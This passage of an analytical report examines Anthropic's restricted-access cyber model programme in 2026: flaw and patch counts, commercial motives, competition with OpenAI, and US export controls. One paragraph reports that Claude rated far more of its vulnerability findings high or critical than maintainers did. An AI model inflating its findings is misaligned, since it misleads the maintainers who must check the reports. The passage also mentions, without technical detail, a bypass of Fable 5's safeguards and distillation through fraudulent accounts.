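| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the candidates are waiting for human review. An outside security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the people who maintain the project, often volunteers. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, which left roughly 28,000 that nobody outside Anthropic had assessed.

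The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer does not intend to fix it.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April and calls the results a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes. Just 15 of them came in the two months since September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. But his total covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings separate from its dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That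 figure was 421 when Garrity checked it in September, so maintainers had patched about 200 more by November. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion because it publishes two totals that do not match.

Garrity also notes that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, which he takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, so the increase mostly reflects repeats within Anthropic's findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence for his worry, identifying 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders are finding these flaws independently, attackers can too.

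Claude also tends to overstate its findings. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers graded, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data transfer tool, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because its maintainers cannot keep up with the number of reports from all sources. Anthropic can reply that it sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. That is fair to the maintainers who asked, but they still have to do the checking.

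By November, Garrity had traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He concludes that the danger was overstated. But a head start that works would also leave few flaws for attackers to exploit, so the low number of exploited flaws is consistent with either explanation. The 442 entries also exclude most of the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

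### Fixes that spread and fixes that stay inside one firm

Whether an outsider gains from a repair depends mostly on who else runs the repaired code.

| Where the flaw is | Example | Who gains from the fix | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that many organisations install | Firefox, wolfSSL, Apache's projects | Everyone who runs it | Install the update |
| A service that one company runs for others | Cloudflare's systems | The company and its customers | Usually nothing |
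| Software that one organisation uses | A bank's internal payment system | The organisation and the people who depend on it | Nothing |

A bank that repairs its own payment system protects its depositors, but a rival bank with a similar mistake in its own code is no safer. It could even be worse off if criminals move on to easier targets. iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* (2026) reports that the US cyber agency is using Mythos on government code. This use also mostly belongs in the last row, except where other organisations use the same code.

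Nobody outside Anthropic can sort the 129,000 flaws into these rows. If most were in software that many organisations install, the security case for Glasswing is strong and could justify giving the first places to a few very large vendors. If most were in private systems, the partners mainly protected themselves and their customers, and outsiders have a much stronger claim that they lost something by being refused. Anthropic's choice of vendors in June suggests that it cared about this difference. A count of flaws by type of software would be more informative than another large total and would not help attackers much.

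Since August, Anthropic has offered Mythos 5 scans to business customers, a partial remedy for firms that need help with their own private code. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

#### The update still has to arrive

Even a shared fix can hurt people who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Attackers took an average of 7 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2018, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026). A clinic that updates its systems once a month may therefore be in more danger for a few weeks after a patch is released than it was when nobody knew about the flaw. The best counterargument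 is that someone would probably have found the flaw soon anyway, and perhaps kept quiet about it.

Eight in ten organisations had a security incident in the past year through a flaw their own team had already listed, according to a survey of 902 professionals reported in Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents* (2026). Nearly all of those that took four to seven days to fix serious flaws had such an incident, but the rate was much lower among those that took one to three days. The survey does not prove that speed made the difference, since well-run organisations are probably better at other things too. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that finding more flaws will by itself make people safer.

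The security firm Rapid7 also counted 8,539 disclosures of high or critical flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026). It is unclear how much of the increase is due to Glasswing, because few of the year's CVE entries credit Anthropic and partners often publish their own entries.

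### How long the head start has lasted

An organisation without access benefits from a shared fix only if the checking, patching and installing all finish before attackers get a similar model. With $h$ for the head start, measured from the date when the finder got access, the condition is

$$\tau_{\text{check}} + \tau_{\text{patch}} + \tau_{\text{install}} < h.$$

Suppose $h$ is six months, or about 183 days. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If a hospital then needs 90 days to install the update, Anthropic and the security firms have 79 days to find the flaw, check it and report it. Many of the 28,000 unassessed candidate flaws have probably already missed that deadline.

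In June Anthropic said it expected "many other AI companies" to catch up within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse (quoted in Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026). That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it has only just begun.

OpenAI took less time than that. Two of its models now perform well above Mythos Preview's results in AISI's April tests, and according to Axios's source it was already finishing a similar model then, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have been only weeks. Google has also had a restricted cyber model since July, though that alone does not prove that it matches Mythos Preview. Two rivals are fewer than the "many" in the forecast, and both companies restrict the hacking work that the public can do with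 their models. The worrying part of the forecast, a model this strong without working safeguards, has not happened so far.

So ordinary criminals will probably get this capability when a model that anyone can download catches up, which AISI thinks may happen in 2027. If it happens at the start of the year, the launch partners will have had a head start of almost nine months, and the security teams that could first apply in October will have had less than three. If it happens at the end of the year, those figures will be nearly 21 months and less than 15. A well-funded state might get there sooner by building its own model or stealing one.

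Even the longest of these periods looks short compared with the time repairs take. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, a little over three a day. At that pace, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take almost four years to clear. Some of those reports are wrong and others are recent, but even if only half need a patch, the work would take nearly two years, and Anthropic keeps finding more flaws.

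Anthropic accepts part of this. When it announced its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It now offers free, regular scans to open-source projects and sends engineers on site to help the defenders of critical infrastructure. The engineers address the shortage more directly than the scans do, because maintainers like Stenberg already have more reports than they can read.

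## How do revenue and rivalry shape the choice of early users?

Repairs spread furthest when they start with the companies that make the most widely used software, and those companies are also the customers an AI lab most wants. A lab could therefore choose very similar early users whether it cared only about security or only about money. Most of Anthropic's commercial interests are documented in its price lists, its cloud contracts and the prospectus it filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026. Critics still have to infer that any of these interests decided who got Mythos Preview, and some of their inferences are much better than others.

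### Prices and free credits

Since April, Anthropic has cut the price of its strongest cyber models by about two thirds. Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could buy it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants, after their free credits | 25 | 125 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | 10 | 50 |
| June | Fable 5 | Anyone | 10 | 50 |
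| November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified organisations | 8 | 40 |

Quartz (2026) reported the June price cut, and Nolan (2026) notes that the new price was still twice that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most advanced model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists the November price.

Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, suspected in April that money had helped shape the launch. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, he supported using the model to fix bugs first, but observed that Anthropic had limited access to companies that had plenty of money and were willing to spend it.

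The sums in Glasswing itself were small, however. The free credits were worth up to $100 million at list price, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, going by The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even if the partners had used up every credit in three months and then paid for the same amount of work each quarter, they would have added less than 1 percent to quarterly sales. The larger gain would come from a customer like JPMorganChase, which might reorganise its security work around Claude and then buy Claude for everything else, though this is a guess based on how big companies usually buy software.

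Prices since June are evidence against Anthropic charging a premium for exclusivity. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, cost the same as Mythos 5, so vetted users paid nothing extra for a model with fewer safeguards. The preview's April price was two and a half times as high, which may have reflected its scarcity or what it cost to run.

### Partners that own part of Anthropic

Five of the eleven launch partners now own shares in Anthropic. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion at the November listing price, according to The Tech Portal. Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, as did AMD, TSMC and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

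Anthropic has also promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic completed the Amazon agreement in April, the month it launched Glasswing.

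Anthropic's prospectus explains why it needs to stay on good terms with these companies. It relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and the big cloud providers have AI models of their own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the warning that a provider could favour its own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, and that Anthropic would lose customers as a result. Anthropic could offer such a supplier something valuable in early access to Mythos. The three cloud companies also resell Claude, so a Glasswing partner that used the model through Amazon brought Amazon business.

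The dependence is documented, but it is an inference that Anthropic offered early access as a favour, and the dates and names support it only weakly. Broadcom bought its shares seven months after Glasswing began. AMD and TSMC took part in the same sale without being launch partners, and three launch partners, Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, did not take part. More importantly, anyone who wanted to secure a large share of the world's software would have put Amazon, Google and Microsoft among their first choices.

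Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to build products that compete with software companies, and he points out that keeping their best models off the market would suit that plan. Anthropic's list of early users is poor evidence of such a motive, because it includes Google and Microsoft, which sell AI themselves, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which might have had the most to fear from an AI model that does security work.

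In the documentary *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Emily Chang asked Amodei who was really in control, given that his backers are also his partners and rivals. Amodei answered that he has kept calling for limits on chip exports to China despite disagreement from some chip makers, and did so again after signing more deals with them. Amazon and Google also hold non-voting shares, according to thezvi. Amodei's answer is good evidence that investors do not control what he says about chips. It is weaker evidence about early access, where investors' wishes and the security case favor the same choices, so he has had little to resist.

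### Scarce computing capacity

Thompson's main argument is that an AI lab keeps all of its chips busy, so serving one customer means not serving another. Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models in April, and users were complaining that Claude had got worse. If it had given Mythos to subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, they would have used a lot of computing time without paying more. Limiting the launch to companies that pay by the token avoids this problem.

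OpenAI repeated the argument to its investors that week. In a note reported by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), it said it had added capacity faster than Anthropic. According to The Edge Singapore, which reprinted the story, the note also cited Thompson for the idea that a shortage might have influenced the Mythos decision. The note adds no independent evidence, because OpenAI is a competitor and was repeating an outside analyst's conjecture.

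Some US officials had similar doubts. Anthropic proposed to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the White House objected, partly because its AI adviser David Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". Anthropic has also said that only safety motivated the restriction, but Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, observes that its reliability problems intensified accusations to the contrary.

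Both sides may be right, because a company growing as fast as Anthropic can be badly short of chips for its subscribers and still have plenty for 120 security teams. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth in computing, and that its revenue then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected high demand, so computing capacity did affect the pace of a public launch. But capacity cannot explain why Mythos 5.2 is now limited to verified organisations while anybody can buy Fable 5.2. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so a request to either should take about the same amount of computing, and a shortage of chips alone would be no reason to restrict only one of them. At most, capacity helped to keep the April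 list short.

### Publicity

OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to a firm that builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. In an internal memo seen by CNBC and quoted in the newsletter Universe of AI, OpenAI's chief revenue officer described Anthropic's strategy as built on "fear, restriction" and control by an elite.

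Altman's comparison has the money going in the wrong direction, at least at first, because the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit for the chosen customers. His point about being picked is stronger. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which few companies would do for a product on general sale.

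A claim can be good marketing and also true, so it matters whether the model was as strong as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. The result supports Anthropic on exploit building, which the company gave as a main reason for the limited launch, but it does little to address Schneier's complaint about finding flaws.

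OpenAI's conduct also weakens Altman's charge. It put its most permissive cyber models behind an approval process too, so it evidently thought that open sale carried some risk. Amodei replied, in the interview with Chang, that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially. That is probably true of sales in the following months. But a reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell may be worth more than a few months of sales, and nobody outside the company can show which mattered more to its managers. The decision clearly brought publicity, but the claim that publicity was a motive remains an inference.

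### Influence over regulators

Mythos also changed Anthropic's standing in Washington. Earlier in the year the company had fallen out with the Defense Department over military use of its models, and the White House had considered an order to remove its products from government systems. After Mythos appeared, agencies started testing it despite the dispute, and the White House began to repair relations, as Axios reported on 1 May.

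Anthropic was open about wanting a role in policy. In the Glasswing announcement, it mentioned continuing talks with US officials about what the model could do, offered to help governments assess the risks, and invited other AI companies to join it in setting industry standards. A critic can reasonably say that this gives an unelected company a lot of influence, since it picks the first users, briefs officials and proposes the standards. The best answer is Anthropic's suggestion, in the same announcement, that an independent body might be the ideal long-term home for the work.

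If Anthropic meant to win the government's goodwill, it had little success. In June the government ordered it to deny foreigners access to its strongest models. The Defense Department then said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's products, as Fortune (2026) reported that month.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout these months. Three days after Glasswing launched, Fortune (2026) called withholding Mythos an unusual stance for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly planning to list, but said it could pay off in the long run. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent draft listing papers to the US regulator. The next day it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. On 19 November its shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

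By 1 May, Anthropic already wanted to admit about 70 more companies, but the government's objections had held up the expansion, so the June dates are less suspicious than they look. The prospectus is better evidence of a link between caution and money. Anthropic warns in it that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, and cites its trusted-access programmes as a protection against misuse. It is therefore presenting user vetting to investors as part of the business they are buying into.

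A listing also creates pressure to widen access. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. On The Tech Portal's figures, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and at its third-quarter pace Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the share sale, so it can wait for a while. In the longer run it has to sell far more tokens, which means admitting more customers and blocking fewer of their requests.

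David Hsu, a Wharton business professor, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as it needed before deploying new systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot force a wider release. But the founders' own wealth still depends on the share price, and their control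 does not reduce Anthropic's computing bills.

### Why a list cannot prove a motive

An invented example shows how little an outsider can learn from a list of early users. A lab has two early-access places and four applicants. It scores each applicant on revenue and on security value, meaning how much the applicant's repairs would protect other people. Each applicant also takes up staff time for checking its security, setting up its access and helping with the first findings.

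| Applicant | Security value | Revenue value | Staff needed (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Bank-software vendor | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Foreign grid operator | 70 | 40 | 1 |
| Open-source maintainer | 85 | 0 | 3 |

Ignore the staff for now. If $S$ is security value, $R$ is revenue value and $w$ is the weight that the lab gives to revenue, the lab ranks applicants by

$$S + wR.$$

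When $w = 0$, the lab considers only security and admits the cloud company and the maintainer. Each unit of $w$ adds 40 points to the grid operator's score and none to the maintainer's, so the grid operator overtakes the maintainer when $70 + 40w > 85$, or $w > 0.375$. Above that weight, the lab admits the cloud company and the grid operator. An observer who knew these scores might conclude that the lab had traded the security of open-source software for a paying customer.

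Now suppose the lab ignores revenue but has only two units of staff. The maintainer is a volunteer with no security team, so the lab's staff would have to do much of the checking. That would take three units, so the lab cannot admit the maintainer. The bank-software vendor would use both units and yield 80 points of security value, while the cloud company and the grid operator would use one unit each and yield 160 points together. The lab therefore admits the cloud company and the grid operator, the same users that the lab seeking revenue chose.

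A better test is what a lab does when it has more staff. With four units, a lab that cares only about security drops the grid operator and admits the maintainer, for a total of 175, while a lab with $w$ above 0.375 keeps the grid operator.

On this test, Anthropic's record is fairly good. The Linux Foundation was included from the start. Since then Anthropic has sent thousands of open-source findings through outside security firms, and it now offers free scans to projects that will probably never pay it. A lab short of staff would do these things as its limits eased. But they cost little compared with its revenue and were good publicity before a listing, so even this evidence is inconclusive.

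### OpenAI opens a wider door

On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused less security work. It could analyse compiled programs, including old software whose source code is unavailable. OpenAI took applications instead of inviting partners, and it aimed to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. IDM presented the scheme as the more realistic route for security staff in Australia and New Zealand, because Glasswing had no partner from either country. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, saw the announcement as deliberate criticism of how Anthropic picked partners.

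OpenAI had a fair claim to the idea, since it had opened its trusted-access pilot in February, along with $10 million in security grants, when hardly anyone had heard of Mythos. It also had a commercial reason to want broad access. In the leaked memo, its revenue chief complained that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers, many of whom buy AI through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's cyber models became available there only in December.

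The difference between the two labs shrank as the models improved. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that OpenAI at first gave its next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, and that the model still refused to steal credentials or write malware. Other approved members got a milder version. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, and by autumn both labs were vetting applicants in tiers.

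#### How close the two labs were

AISI's tests that spring suggested that OpenAI had almost caught up. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That gap is far too small to rank the models. If both had a one-in-four chance of success on each run, their scores would still differ in about four out of five such comparisons.

Those results are now out of date, since both of OpenAI's Astra models have beaten AISI's harder test. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, according to the product page for Mythos 5.2, but the scores are not comparable because each lab uses its own version of the benchmark, with its own tasks.

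Comparisons among Anthropic's own models are more useful. Opus 5.5, from the less restricted family, scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7 percent. Increasingly, the scarce resource is permission to use a model without its safeguards, which only the labs can grant.

#### Europe and the banks

When one lab turned customers away, its rivals soon made them offers. After Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos, OpenAI said it would give the EU its latest model, and the French company Mistral was reportedly discussing a similar cybersecurity model with European banks, according to Semafor. ENISA then joined Glasswing in June.

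OpenAI's offer may have pushed Anthropic to admit ENISA. The order of events fits, but Anthropic also needed time to settle its expansion with the US government, and it may have planned to admit the agency all along. OpenAI's generosity deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's caution, since the EU regulates OpenAI too, and helping is an obvious way to stay on good terms with a regulator. The EU was still better off with an offer than without one. A French alternative could improve the banks' bargaining position even if it is weaker than Mythos, as long as it is good enough for most of the routine work.

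### Open-weight models as a limit on scarcity

A lab can keep access scarce only while nobody else releases a similar model for free. In June, around the time the US government's order led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that, according to Dawn, performed nearly as well as the best American models on several benchmarks. No company or government can withdraw such a model once people have copies.

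Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. DeepSeek, another Chinese maker of open models, now leads there. The drop is large, but OpenRouter's users have already chosen to switch between models, and large banks mostly buy in other ways. Most of the period came before the June shutdown, so price probably explains more of the change than fear of losing access.

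A hospital or bank that a lab has refused can fall back on an open model without anyone's approval. Open models also limit what the labs can charge, but criminals get them at the same time and on the same terms. So far, open models probably lack the strongest hacking skills. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China will not want models as strong as Mythos to be open either. If he is right, open models may stop limiting the labs' power at the level where early access matters most.

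#### Why labs want to stop copying

Thompson sees competition from open models as a reason for the restricted launch. Chinese developers can catch up quickly through distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, few enough to go unnoticed on a public service, but distillation would be much harder to hide if only 50 known organisations had access.

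In Thompson's account, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public partly to protect its prices, because customers who can run a good copy for the cost of the computing will not pay Anthropic's margin. He has no document to support this, but the incentive is real, and he believes that such copying happens.

Anything that slows copying protects Anthropic's margins and also helps defenders, because a copied model with no safeguards would shorten their head start. An outsider cannot separate the two motives, and perhaps Anthropic's managers cannot either. Amodei can point to one earlier case where the company gave up money. He says cutting off customers in China cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of revenue.

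### Does competition loosen vetting?

Competition between labs changes who gets in even if no lab lowers its standards. Suppose each lab refuses an honest applicant with probability $q$ and accepts a malicious one with probability $p$, independently of the other labs. If each applicant tries $n$ labs, every lab refuses an honest applicant with probability $q^n$, and at least one lab accepts a malicious applicant with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

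If $q$ is 30 percent and $p$ is 2 percent, both invented values, a single lab wrongly rejects 30 percent of honest applicants and admits 2 percent of malicious ones. With three labs, the chance that all of them reject an honest applicant falls to 2.7 percent, but the chance that at least one admits a malicious applicant rises to 5.9 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the access, and a single group with a strong model could do a lot.

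Real labs do not make mistakes independently. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check applicants, so a forged identity that fools it for one lab may well fool it for the other, and an honest person whose documents fail the check at one lab may also fail it at the other. Both changes in the example are therefore probably smaller in practice.

The greater worry is that labs will lower their standards to win customers from each other. Some evidence supports this worry. Within six months, Anthropic went from inviting users privately to aiming to process the simplest applications in two days, and Google's programme passed 650 members in even less time.

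Over the same months, however, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their login rules, which makes approved accounts harder to steal. The quick decisions also apply mainly to the tier with the least offensive power. So the labs have widened access while keeping the strongest tools behind stricter checks, roughly as a careful lab would do as its safeguards improved. The missing refusal figures would make it clearer whether standards have slipped.

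Amodei thinks that competition can raise standards. He argues that once most of the industry behaves responsibly, the remaining companies have to go along or look bad, and he says some competitors do so grudgingly. He clearly counts Anthropic among the responsible companies. OpenAI could also claim that it led and Anthropic followed, since it ran an open application process for eight months before Anthropic adopted one with several tiers. OpenAI has copied Anthropic's tight restriction of its strongest models, Anthropic has copied OpenAI's open application form, and defenders have gained from both.

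## How did the US government gain a say over who gets access?

Rivalry between the labs only partly explains why their rules became similar in 2026. From the spring, the US government was also influencing the lists of early users, and in June it cleared individual customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress passed no law giving it this role. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting labs to cooperate, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its much older export-control powers against Anthropic.

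### Testing without choosing

The government had tested unreleased models for about two years without having a say in who could use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and its predecessor have had public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI measured what the models could do, and the labs decided how to act on the results.

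Mythos Preview gave officials a reason to want more than that. When the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to enlarge Glasswing, it could not block the plan by withholding a licence. But Anthropic was trying to repair its relations with Washington, and ignoring the objection would have made that harder.

Meanwhile, the administration was divided over an order on AI security. Lawfare called the draft's section on vetting "conspicuously hands-off" because developers could choose whether to show a model to the government at all. Even so, the White House called off the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Their loudest complaint was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Tillipman finds another worry more telling, that a voluntary review could become a licensing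 requirement. Trump signed a revised version 12 days later that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

### The order of 2 June

The section on access, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is addressed to federal agencies. It imposes no duty on the labs. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up an arrangement with four parts:

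1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models pass it and become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
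4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nobody may read the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order has no rule about public release. If a lab plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October, government testers could have it from 1 September. The lab could then open it to everyone on 2 October, the following spring, or never. Press reports of a 30-day review before public release therefore misdescribe the order, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. A lab and the government could also agree to keep a model among the partners indefinitely.

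The order doesn't define "trusted partner", as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. It sets no criteria for a partner's size, nationality, security record or importance to the public. Anthropic's standard for Glasswing was loose, but more specific than the order's.

The clause on licences limits only what officials can do under that one section and leaves their powers under other laws, including export law, unchanged. Another clause rules out any new right that someone could enforce in court, so a company that the government keeps off a list cannot sue under the order. Tillipman adds that the NSA director can call a model covered without waiting for its developer to volunteer.

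This moved the main decision from a civilian standards office to an intelligence agency. About a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tillipman. Testing continued, but outsiders could no longer read the results.

Other parts of the order could widen access. Trump told the US cyber agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would be among a lab's most valuable customers. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which was sensible because thousands of reports were waiting for maintainers.

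Both labs welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. That was a fair reading of the text, but in less than two weeks the Commerce Department did something the order had not mentioned.

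### Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government received a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials considered the workaround dangerous, but Anthropic considered it minor.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives two accounts of Friday 12 June. One official said that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details.

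Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reports that it came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and required Anthropic to get government approval before making the two models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the directive barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

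According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it could be sure of excluding foreigners only by excluding everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. American hospitals and banks were among those who lost access.

The government blamed Anthropic for the export controls on the latest AI models. Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's statement that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration had issued the controls reluctantly. Another official, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called them a last resort.

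Anthropic complied but disputed the process. It replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. Both sides agree that officials asked, that Anthropic declined, and that the controls followed the same day. They disagree about whether Anthropic knew enough to judge the request, and an outsider can hardly settle that because most of the exchange took place by telephone.

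Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Two weeks later, the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations, while the public model was still offline. Anthropic announced the end of the controls around 1 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually. Mythos 5 was open only to US organisations at first, and Anthropic promised to coordinate with the government before admitting the other Glasswing partners, so foreign agencies had to wait longer.

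### OpenAI accepts a list of about 20

Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

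The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

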